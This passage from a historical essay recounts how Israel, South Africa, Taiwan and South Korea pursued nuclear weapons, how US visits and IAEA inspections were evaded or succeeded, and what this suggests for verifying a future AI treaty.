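President Kennedy took a harder line. He thought that if the United States could not restrain a small, friendly country, it would have little hope of restraining West Germany and others. American scientists visited Dimona in May 1961 and September 1962, but the second visit was so hurried that officials began looking for a better system. In January 1963 intelligence analysts told Kennedy that the reactor could soon make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

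From April 1963 Kennedy insisted on two inspections a year, in an exchange that the National Security Archive (2019) has published in full. The frequency mattered because fuel for weapons-grade plutonium spends only a short time in the reactor. American officials thought Israel could replace it every six months, so inspectors who came once a year could miss a whole load of fuel.

Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject by writing to Kennedy about the danger of "another Holocaust" and asking for a guarantee of Israel's security. Kennedy thought a guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states, and kept asking about Dimona. In June he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister,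 Levi Eshkol, on 5 July.

Some of Eshkol's advisers saw this as an ultimatum. It was unusual because the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no law or agreement, as the National Security Archive points out in *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange*. After more than six weeks, Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle but avoided promising two a year. The first visit took place in January 1964, two months after Kennedy's assassination.

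### What the visitors saw

The American teams never found the reprocessing plant. Their conclusions became harder to reconcile with events as Israel got closer to a bomb:

| Visit | What the American team concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | The Israelis had concealed nothing | Building the reactor under a plan that included reprocessing |
| January 1964 | The team had inspected every significant facility; a bomb would take two or three years from a decision to build one | Building the reprocessing plant |
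| January 1965 | There was "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme at Dimona | Finishing the reprocessing plant |
| 1966 | There was no sign of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made 3 kilograms of plutonium | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction | Weeks from assembling its first devices |

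Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid the underground plant and disguised other parts of the site so that Dimona looked like a training centre for a future nuclear power industry. The journalist Seymour Hersh, relying on anonymous Israeli sources, wrote that they even built a fake control room that showed misleading readings. In 1965 the director, Manes Pratt, told the visitors that his research programme had no approved budget for the coming year. The slowdown was real, but it also made the civilian story more believable.

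The terms of the visits made all this much easier. In *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021), Cohen and Burr describe how Eshkol tried to postpone the next visit until after the Israeli election of November 1965. American officials calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to build a reprocessing plant and make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. They insisted on going sooner and drew up stricter rules that would give their scientists at least two days, full access to the reactor and its operating records, and the right to take their own measurements.

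Eshkol rejected the rules. He said the Americans were invited guests, not inspectors, and that anything more would infringe Israel's sovereignty. President Johnson's government accepted this. On a Saturday in January 1965, three scientists spent ten hours at Dimona. Their hosts ended the visit before the team had seen inside every building, but the team thought it had seen enough.

In 1963 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that visits without access to the site's records could not show whether Israel was using the material for weapons. The commission also preferred not to send its regular safeguards inspectors, because other countries might suspect them of spying. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake by letting inspectors tour a data centre without checking its records or measuring what the chips were doing.

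Israel's project had included a reprocessing plant from the start, but analysts believed that Israel had no such plant, that building one would require a new political decision, and that they would probably notice such a decision. This mistake made the visits look more reassuring than they were. According to Burr and Cohen's *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024), a committee of American intelligence specialists had correctly concluded on 2 December 1960 that the project included reprocessing. In all the later American assessments Burr and Cohen have found, reprocessing remained an open question until the late 1960s, and they cannot explain why the earlier finding disappeared.

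The United States had another chance in February 1967, when Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished or nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office found parts of this plausible and wanted the next team of visiting scientists to investigate. It is unclear what those scientists knew about the warning when they visited in April, but they ruled out a reprocessing plant without qualification.

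### The understanding of 1969

In 1968 Johnson's officials hoped to use a sale of F-4 Phantom fighter jets to get Israel to sign the new treaty. Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and the American negotiator, Paul Warnke, took this to mean that it would not have any. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that a country introduced a weapon only by testing it and announcing it. Warnke later told Cohen that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

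The jets had still not been delivered when President Nixon took office in January 1969. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes a secret argument within his government over whether to withhold them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to stop the Israeli programme with inducements and penalties. Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle East policy at the State Department, thought serious pressure would cause a political fight at home and half-measures would fail. A group of senior officials agreed to ask Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to possess nuclear weapons, but Nixon did not want to use the jets as leverage. When two officials put these requests to Rabin in July, he avoided answering.

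On 26 September Nixon met Golda Meir, who had become prime minister that year, alone in the Oval Office. Nobody has found a record of what they said. Cohen and Burr infer that Meir probably acknowledged that Israel could make nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the president had mainly wanted Israel not to test a weapon or introduce one visibly. This was close to Rabin's definition. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty, and Nixon's government had by then stopped the visits to Dimona.

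The understanding became the basis for nuclear opacity, Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Israel has never acknowledged a test, though some people suspect it conducted one in 1979. It kept the policy even after Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described the site's secrets to the Sunday Times in 1986.

Opacity suited both governments. Egypt's president had said that an Israeli nuclear weapons programme would mean war, and without an announcement or a test he was probably under less pressure to act. The United States could keep supporting the NPT without publicly confronting a friend. But this gave the country best placed to expose the programme a reason to keep quiet. In 1975 the State Department would not endorse the CIA's view that Israel had the bomb, even in a classified hearing of Congress. A treaty to slow AI would have a similar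 weakness if it relied on governments to report cheating by their allies.

### What firmer pressure might have done

Ignorance explains only part of the American failure. Officials did not know about the reprocessing plant, but they had known about the reactor for years, suspected its purpose and accepted visits too limited to settle whether they were right. It is less clear whether a tougher policy would have stopped Israel.

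The best opportunity to stop the project was probably before 1960. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had discovered Dimona a year or two earlier, it might have ended the project by pressuring France and Norway. This is plausible because Israel still depended on foreign suppliers, and the United States had refused to sell it a comparable reactor without strict safeguards. But Saint-Gobain kept working after de Gaulle withdrew official support, which suggests that pressure on the French government might not have been enough. And if Brugioni's account of the photographs is true, earlier detection would have made no difference, because Eisenhower already knew and chose not to act.

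Cohen and Burr think that in the mid-1960s the Americans would have had "a fighting chance" of seeing through the deception if Johnson had forced Israel to accept the stricter rules. But they also call the failure "practically unavoidable", because France had hidden the full extent of the deal, American leaders did not want a confrontation and Israel was willing to go to great lengths to protect the project. These views are hard to reconcile. The first is more convincing on detection, because operating records and independent measurements would have been much harder to fake than a guided tour, and Eshkol told colleagues in 1963 that he was afraid the visitors would find the plant.

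Finding the plant would not necessarily have stopped it. Kennedy's threat won regular visits but did not slow the work at Dimona, and nobody knows whether he would have carried it out. Accounts of Nixon's choice differ. *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* in the Los Angeles Times describes an administration that wanted to prevent an Israeli bomb but was powerless because cancelling the jets would have been politically disastrous at home. Cohen and Burr portray Nixon and Kissinger as doubtful about the NPT from the start and more willing to tolerate friendly countries' nuclear weapons. Cancelling the jets would have hurt Nixon politically, but he gave up the threat before finding out whether Israel would yield. By then it was probably too late to prevent an Israeli bomb, though perhaps not too late to get Israel to sign the treaty.

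No American president offered Israel a security guarantee in exchange for giving up the bomb, though Ben-Gurion had requested a guarantee. He may have asked mainly to distract Kennedy from Dimona, and Israel might have accepted a guarantee and continued the programme in secret. Any such bargain would therefore still have needed the inspections that Eshkol refused.

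## How did South Africa build the bomb in secret, and how was it found out?

Like Israel, South Africa built its bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It made six nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and joined the treaty in July 1991. It is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

The South African government hid less than the Israeli government. It announced its enrichment plant in 1970 and concealed only what the uranium was for. Robert Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who later examined the programme for the IAEA, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that IAEA inspectors regularly visited a research reactor, a laboratory and a power station under older, limited agreements. These agreements did not cover the enrichment plant.

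### Explosives for mining

South Africa mines a lot of uranium, which would be a more valuable export if enriched. By the end of 1967 scientists at the state's Atomic Energy Board could enrich uranium in a laboratory. Their method, which they largely developed themselves, sent uranium gas mixed with hydrogen spiralling at high speed through a small fixed tube. More of the heavy uranium-238 left through the side, so the gas that reached the end was slightly richer in uranium-235. In 1970 the prime minister, John Vorster, told parliament about plans for a pilot plant and stressed its peaceful purpose. Builders started work on the plant, called the Y-Plant, the next year at Valindaba, near Pretoria.

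Bomb research also began under a civilian label. The United States was studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and South African officials wondered whether such explosions could help with mining. In 1971 the minister of mines approved secret preliminary work. A history of the programme published by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) reports that only three engineers worked on the mechanics of a bomb at this stage. They tested a scale model with a non-nuclear projectile in May 1974. That year Vorster approved the development of a nuclear explosive and a test site.

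Officials disagree about when the programme's purpose became military. F. W. de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974 in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the official change at about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973. The date matters little in practice, because an explosive for moving rock needs the same uranium as a bomb and much the same design.

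### A bomb that needed no test

South Africa chose a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. The pieces are large enough to explode only when joined. Engineers can check most of this design without a nuclear explosion. In 1976, South African engineers successfully tested the mechanism by firing a full-scale model with a projectile of natural uranium, which behaves mechanically like enriched uranium but cannot explode. Later, in an isolated building at the Pelindaba research centre, staff briefly started a chain reaction in the bomb's enriched uranium to confirm their calculations. The United States had dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Plutonium bombs are harder to trust without a test because they rely on implosion, in which explosives must squeeze a core evenly from all sides.

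The simple design took about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per device, containing roughly twice the uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon. The Y-Plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 an uncontrolled reaction between the uranium gas and hydrogen shut the plant down, and it delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. ISIS estimates that over its lifetime the plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent, enough for seven devices.

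In 1979 the government gave the job of building the bombs to Armscor, the state arms company. Stumpf describes an orderly pace of slightly less than one device a year after 1982. But Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, found that a serious safety defect left South Africa without a usable weapon between 1982 and 1988, and that Armscor completed most of the usable ones in 1988 and 1989. Kelley's account of this period is probably more reliable, since he examined the designs himself and had no part in making them. By the end there were five weapons, a demonstration device suitable only for an underground test and an unfinished seventh device.

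Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The dollar figure is probably too low, because the rand was worth much more in the early 1980s. Even so, the programme cost far less than the $2 billion Manhattan Project.

### The test site in the Kalahari

By 1977 the Atomic Energy Board had drilled two shafts, 385 and 216 metres deep, at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. South African officials later said they had planned a "cold test" for that August, a rehearsal with instruments and a dummy core. ISIS finds this plausible, and the fact that the Y-Plant had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium supports it.

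A Soviet satellite spotted the site around the start of August. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asked President Carter in a letter for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state. He sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on 8 August.

It is unclear whether the Americans had already seen the site. According to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, they appear to have had similar satellite images and not told Britain. But the draft American reply to Brezhnev, in *Letter, Warren Christopher to William Hyland* (1977), included a request for the site's coordinates, size and layout. Officials would hardly have needed these if they had identified the site, so perhaps they had the pictures but had not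 noticed the shafts. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, told ISIS that the Soviet Union had raised the programme with Washington in 1976 and suggested bombing the Y-Plant. This is weak evidence, because he was repeating what a Russian had told him.

The Americans moved fast after Brezhnev's letter. Officials argued for immediate action in a paper of 13 August, published by the National Security Archive, because they did not expect conclusive evidence soon and delay might allow a test. The next day the U.S. Department of State (1977) told a French minister that American intelligence had confirmed the site's existence. It added that their two countries, as South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, had a responsibility to prevent an explosion. On 22 August the French foreign minister publicly warned South Africa of "grave consequences". France had a contract to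 build two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town, and his warning implied that it might cancel. South Africa denied planning a test, but it abandoned the site.

This cooperation between Cold War rivals stopped only the test. The United States also wanted South Africa to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities and join the NPT. South Africa refused, and the Y-Plant kept running. In 1978 the Atomic Energy Board built a smaller device that it could take to the Kalahari quickly if the government wanted to demonstrate a bomb. Governments could make the same mistake with AI if they react to the release of a dangerous model but do nothing about the data centre that trained it.

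In April 1978 the government approved a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power, in the hope that they would intervene. If that failed, it would announce the bomb or explode one underground. Stumpf says the government never went beyond the first stage and never planned to use the bombs in battle. Roger Jardine of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, did not believe this and thought the government would have used them on black Africans to defend white rule.

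Foreign governments learned little more. Eight months after the discovery, American analysts wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to." According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the CIA judged that the Y-Plant could supply enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year, when in practice it supplied enough for less than one. By the 1980s most outside analysts assumed that South Africa had a weapons programme, but the British prime minister told the UK Parliament in 1993 that he had learned of the six devices from de Klerk's announcement.

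### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly blocks the light of the fireball. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA concluded that the flash was probably a nuclear test, but a White House panel thought a test unlikely. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2016) described the other possible cause as sunlight reflected from a small meteoroid or piece of debris near the satellite. More evidence emerged in 1980, and a senior American intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" shaped by politics. Specialists were still arguing about the flash in 2016.

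If the flash was a nuclear test, South Africa probably did not supply the bomb. Stumpf points out that the country's first device received its uranium only in November 1979, two months after the flash, and that South African monitoring stations detected no fallout. He was defending his own organisation, but the IAEA's later accounting partly supports him. A test would have used about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, nearly all that the Y-Plant had made by then, and inspectors would probably have noticed that much missing. An Israeli test remains possible but unproven.

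### Why isolation did not stop the programme

Stumpf argues that foreign pressure eventually made matters worse. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's Safari research reactor and kept the advance payment until 1981. A 1978 US law then blocked the export of uranium that the United States had enriched for Koeberg under contract. Safari was under IAEA safeguards, and the Koeberg contract required them too. In his view, Washington lost what little influence it had.

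South Africa began building the Y-Plant in 1971 and approved a nuclear explosive in 1974, before the Americans cut off the fuel, so the cut-off cannot explain why the programme began. It may have strengthened the government's resolve, and it gave the Y-Plant a useful civilian use in making fuel for Safari.

South Africa also evaded the sanctions against apartheid by secretly buying machine tools, furnaces and other equipment abroad, most of which nuclear export controls did not cover. When engineers could not obtain a seal for the Y-Plant's compressors, they eventually designed their own. The 1979 accident, which stopped deliveries for almost two years, may have delayed the bombs more than any sanction did.

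Perhaps the greatest weakness of sanctions as an incentive for nuclear restraint was that restraint alone would not get them lifted, because other countries were also punishing South Africa for apartheid. Stumpf says his government saw no point in joining the NPT without political reform, because membership alone would not end the country's isolation.

### Why the government gave up its bombs

By 1989 the threat that had justified the bomb was disappearing. South African leaders had feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including up to 50,000 Cuban troops in Angola. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement that the Cubans would leave and Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. The Soviet bloc began to collapse the following year. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon began to dismantle apartheid, so joining the Non-Proliferation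 Treaty could now bring benefits. He later told parliament that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

De Klerk may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a future ANC government. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported that he denied the prospect of black-majority rule had influenced him. South Africa finished dismantling the devices almost three years before the first democratic election, and it destroyed the design information. Both facts are consistent with this motive and with the official explanation, so the available evidence does not show whether the motive played a part.

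It helped that South Africa's armed forces had little attachment to the bombs. Kelley found few signs of military involvement in the programme, and nobody had specified how powerful the explosions should be. The bombs were also unsuited to the war on South Africa's borders. The government had already limited the programme to seven devices in 1985.

### Checking that the programme had ended

De Klerk's government closed the Y-Plant in February 1990 and began taking the devices apart that July, with no foreign inspectors present. He appointed an independent auditor, the physicist W. L. Mouton, to check that workers had accounted for all the nuclear material and destroyed the hardware and designs. In October 1991, after joining the NPT, South Africa gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities. It did not mention its former weapons programme, and the treaty did not require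 it to.

Inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme, because South Africa's inventory included a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Western intelligence agencies also told them about the building at Pelindaba where staff had tested the bomb's uranium, and South Africa let them visit it. The press and the ANC began asking whether the government had hidden some of its uranium. In March 1993 de Klerk revealed the programme and opened its former sites and records. By then the IAEA had made 115 inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa Admits Building, Dismantling Nuclear Weapons*. Stumpf told ISIS that the government had kept quiet partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

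The main check was a material balance. Inspectors compared the uranium-235 that had entered the Y-Plant with the amounts in its products and waste, allowing for gas lost along the way. If less came out than went in, South Africa might have hidden the difference. The waste was the hardest part to account for. It consisted of more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. The plant's staff had never measured their contents precisely because depleted uranium is worth so little. If the records gave 100 tonnes of waste a uranium-235 content of 0.45 per cent, but the true figure was 0.40 per cent, another 50 kilograms would be missing, enough for a South African bomb.

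Inspectors therefore spent 21 months comparing the declared amounts with the plant's operating records. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, all then current or former IAEA officials, stress how much the inspectors needed South African help with closed facilities and old archives. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. This was strong evidence that the declaration was accurate, though the IAEA did not claim to have traced every gram.

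Confirming what had happened to the weapons was harder, because South Africa had already destroyed most of the hardware and records. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine the designs, and he spent about 30 working days in the country on this. As far as he could determine, everything South Africa had declared about the weapons was true. Inspectors once unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site, and traced it to contamination from a workshop. The IAEA also supervised the destruction of the Kalahari shafts.

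South Africa is the best case of outsiders confirming that a secret programme had ended, since no other country has let inspectors verify that it had dismantled finished bombs it built itself. Verification depended on a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed, and it still took a long time. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection, to make medical isotopes. The IAEA lost most of the detailed records of its visits, and a clerk destroyed some of the surviving files in 2009.

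South Africa also made the IAEA agree not to investigate its foreign suppliers, because the companies and people involved could have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. De Klerk's claim that no other country had provided weapons technology or materials therefore went largely unchecked. Kelley thinks the restriction was reasonable and did not prevent the inspectors from confirming that the weapons were gone. But he reports that one former bomb factory was making magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges in 1993. He suspects this work may have helped the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya.

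## Why did Taiwan and South Korea stop?

Taiwan and South Korea stopped before they had any bombs, unlike South Africa, whose government chose to give up finished ones. They stopped largely because the United States, which protected both, insisted. Taiwan's programme lasted about two decades, and the Americans had to halt it twice, in the late 1970s and in 1988.

### The plan of 1967

The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had ruled only Taiwan since losing the Chinese civil war to the Communists in 1949. When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, he feared it would one day use the weapon against the island. Burr (1999) explains in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* that Nationalist leaders did not trust American nuclear forces to deter an attack. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, published by Thinking Taiwan, cites a declassified estimate in which the CIA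 traced the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military research centre that ran the bomb project, directly to the Chinese test.

American diplomats heard about the project early. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a historian with friends in Taiwan's security bureaucracy, told the embassy in Taipei that Chiang was behind it and was having trouble finding nuclear materials and experts. Two months earlier, a power company official had asked a visiting IAEA team to look for a site for an extra reactor. He would not say why, but the embassy learned that the military had prompted the request.

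In 1967 the defence ministry proposed the "Hsin Chu" programme, which consisted of a reactor, a heavy-water plant and a reprocessing plant. The West German company Siemens estimated that it could build all three for $120 million. Chiang asked his science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, to review the plan. *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (Wu, 1988) reproduces his report. Wu thought the plan would cost more than the ministry expected and that Taiwan had too few scientists to carry it out. He also warned that a plutonium plant under military control would make other countries suspect a bomb. He recommended buying only the reactor, accepting IAEA inspection and putting a civilian committee in charge.

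Chiang took the advice and the Siemens deal fell through. Some people at Chungshan called Wu a traitor. In notes he added to the report in 1988, Wu argued that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely, and that Taiwan was too small to absorb a nuclear strike and hit back.

Wu delayed the programme but did not end it. In 1969 Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada for its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which was officially civilian but under military control. The purchase was close to what Wu had recommended, and it gave the bomb project better cover than the ministry's plan would have.

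### A reactor with no research programme

The reactor began operating in April 1973. It was the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and American intelligence analysts thought it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The American embassy learned that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret, that an admiral controlled it and that it had no real research programme. According to the Taipei Times (1999), Taiwan also bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974.

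Taiwan still needed a way to extract the plutonium. INER was building a "hot laboratory", a shielded workshop for handling radioactive fuel. Victor Cheng of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council told the Americans that such a laboratory would separate about 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, Taiwan would have needed more than 26 years to collect the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon.

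Taiwan therefore tried to buy a full-sized reprocessing plant abroad. The United States refused to sell it one in 1969. In late 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that a German company was negotiating to supply parts for a plant. Cheng described the plant as small, but the Americans heard that it would process 50 tonnes of fuel a year. They protested in Bonn and Taipei, and in February 1973 the company withdrew under pressure from its own government. A day after the Americans learned of this, Taiwan's foreign minister told them his government had decided not to buy a plant. By October, Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies.

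Taiwan's legal position made all this harder to police. It had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and so had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. But in 1971 the United Nations expelled Chiang's government and gave China's seat to the Communists, and the IAEA's board would no longer approve new agreements with Taiwan. *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant* (Van Doren, 1972), a memo written at the American arms control agency, explained that inspectors still visited discreetly under older agreements covering American and Canadian supplies. If China forced them to stop, the United States could fall back on its own right to inspect what it had supplied. Canada had no such right and no longer recognised the government in Taipei, so there might have been nobody entitled to inspect the Canadian-supplied reactor, which mattered most.

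The same awkwardness let American officials discourage Taiwan from buying a reprocessing plant without accusing it of wanting a bomb. They told Cheng that the plant would need constant, conspicuous inspections, which might force the IAEA to break off contact with Taiwan altogether.

### The first halt

In 1974 CIA analysts concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how the United States responded. In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again trying to buy a reprocessing plant, and the head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, found signs of secret reprocessing work at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). In September the United States demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan, and Taiwan's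 leader, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that none would. By January 1977 the Americans had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

A team of American experts inspected Taiwan's facilities that month. The ambassador, Leonard Unger, said their findings confirmed his suspicions that INER was acting on an apparent decision to develop the ability to make a nuclear explosive. In March an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told the Americans that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit not covered by the safeguards, through which staff could have removed spent fuel unseen. Inspectors had found no fuel missing, but they had discovered deceptive practices at the reactor.

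President Carter's government now demanded more than a promise. Taiwan had to shut the reactor down, send its plutonium to the United States and stop all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. It also had to avoid any other activity the Americans judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in by April. Taiwan closed the hot laboratory, stopped the reactor and cancelled its latest reprocessing deal. All but a few INER officials believed the reactor had closed for routine maintenance.

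Taiwan depended on support that the United States could withhold. The United States supplied most of the enriched uranium for Taiwan's power stations, and in 1973 an American official warned Cheng that reprocessing could put the island's whole nuclear power programme at risk. A 1978 law allowed the US president to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its commitments. The United States also sold Taiwan arms and was bound by treaty to defend it. American protests to Taiwan's leader would have been less effective without this dependence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

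Even so, the Americans returned within 18 months. In the summer of 1978 they found signs of secret enrichment research at Chungshan, whose director had not wanted them to visit. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he also gave his firmest assurance yet that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the American embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping open the option of developing them.

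The settlement had a serious weakness. The Americans let Taiwan restart the reactor in 1978 on the understanding that Taiwan would convert it to low-enriched fuel, which carried less risk of misuse, but nobody set a firm deadline. Cable titles in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) show that American officials were still discussing the conversion in December 1987, and that the removal of spent fuel was behind schedule. For a decade, Taiwan kept a working, unconverted reactor and much of the fuel containing its plutonium.

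### The revival

At the start of 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, which meant its defence treaty with Taiwan would soon expire. At a symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons despite Taiwan's assurances to Washington: "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer."

The fullest account of what followed is David Albright and Andrea Stricker's 2018 book, whose findings appear in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. The military did not think it could hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that.

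Taiwan did not plan to build a stockpile, because a finished weapon would have been much harder to explain if the Americans found it. It also had nowhere to test one, so scientists simulated nuclear explosions on computers and experimented with conventional explosives. They designed a compact bomb that an attack aircraft could carry inside a modified fuel tank. Taiwan also began building a secret reprocessing plant much larger than the hot laboratory. Most of this work could pass as civilian research, and Albright says American officials did not know how to get past the cover stories.

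### Chang Hsien-yi

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi helped them do it. He had trained in the United States, led INER's work on the simulations and become the institute's deputy director. By his account in Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, the CIA approached him while he was visiting America in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test and made him a regular informant in 1984. A case officer met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei. Chang answered questions about INER's latest projects, checked information that the CIA already had and photographed sensitive documents.

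Chang says he acted because he feared a war. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had threatened to use force if Taiwan got the bomb, and Chang believed him. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened Chang's view that the programme had to stop.

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang out of Taiwan. His wife and children left on 8 January for what his wife thought was a holiday in Tokyo, and he flew to the United States the next day on a false passport. Newspapers in Taipei reported that he might have taken secret blueprints with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, Chang denies taking any documents when he left and says the Americans already had the evidence and only needed him to confirm it, but Albright calls him the most important informant in the case. Both accounts can be true, because some of the evidence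 the Americans already had must have come from the documents Chang had photographed.

The timing had more to do with politics than with the reprocessing plant alone. President Chiang was dying, and Albright and Stricker report that the Reagan administration feared General Hau would seize power and order a bomb. After Chiang died that January, the Americans pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to promise in writing to end the work. Taiwan shut the reactor and filled the reprocessing plant with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for a day. American specialists oversaw the removal of the reactor's heavy water and spent fuel. They completed the main steps within a year, except for removing the fuel, which took longer.

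Some research may have continued. *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan* quotes Hau's published diary, in which he wrote that it was natural for a few scientists not to give up their achievements and asked, "do we have to kill these scientists before America will be put at ease?"

### How close Taiwan came

The BBC reports that people believed Taiwan was one or two years from completing a bomb. Hau's shorter deadline of three to six months was a target for how fast INER should be able to work once it received an order, and INER could not have met it in January 1988. Burr says Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium at the facility the Americans found that month, and the large reprocessing plant was unfinished. An estimate of one or two years is plausible if Taiwan had completed the plant without trouble and its leaders had then decided to build a bomb. There is no good evidence that they had decided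 to build one.

Taiwan was therefore close to having a quick way to make a bomb, but not to having the bomb itself. This was still dangerous because, once the plant was running, Taiwan could have separated the plutonium for its first weapon before the Americans had time to react.

### South Korea

South Korea faced a similar problem in the 1970s. It relied on the United States to deter North Korea, but its president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that American troops would stay. His government started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

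In South Korea, as in Taiwan, the Americans concentrated on the reprocessing plant. Burr thinks authoritarian rule made it easier for Taiwan's leaders to give in, because they could ignore public opinion, and he sees a similar pattern in South Korea. Authoritarian rule may also have made it easier for them to start a secret programme.

South Korea never built a bomb, but in 2004 its government admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in experiments that it had not declared to the IAEA. The quantities were far too small for a weapon. The experiments are poor evidence of a continuing bomb programme, but they show that pressure strong enough to get a large plant cancelled did not prevent small laboratory violations.

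### Early knowledge and the power to act on it

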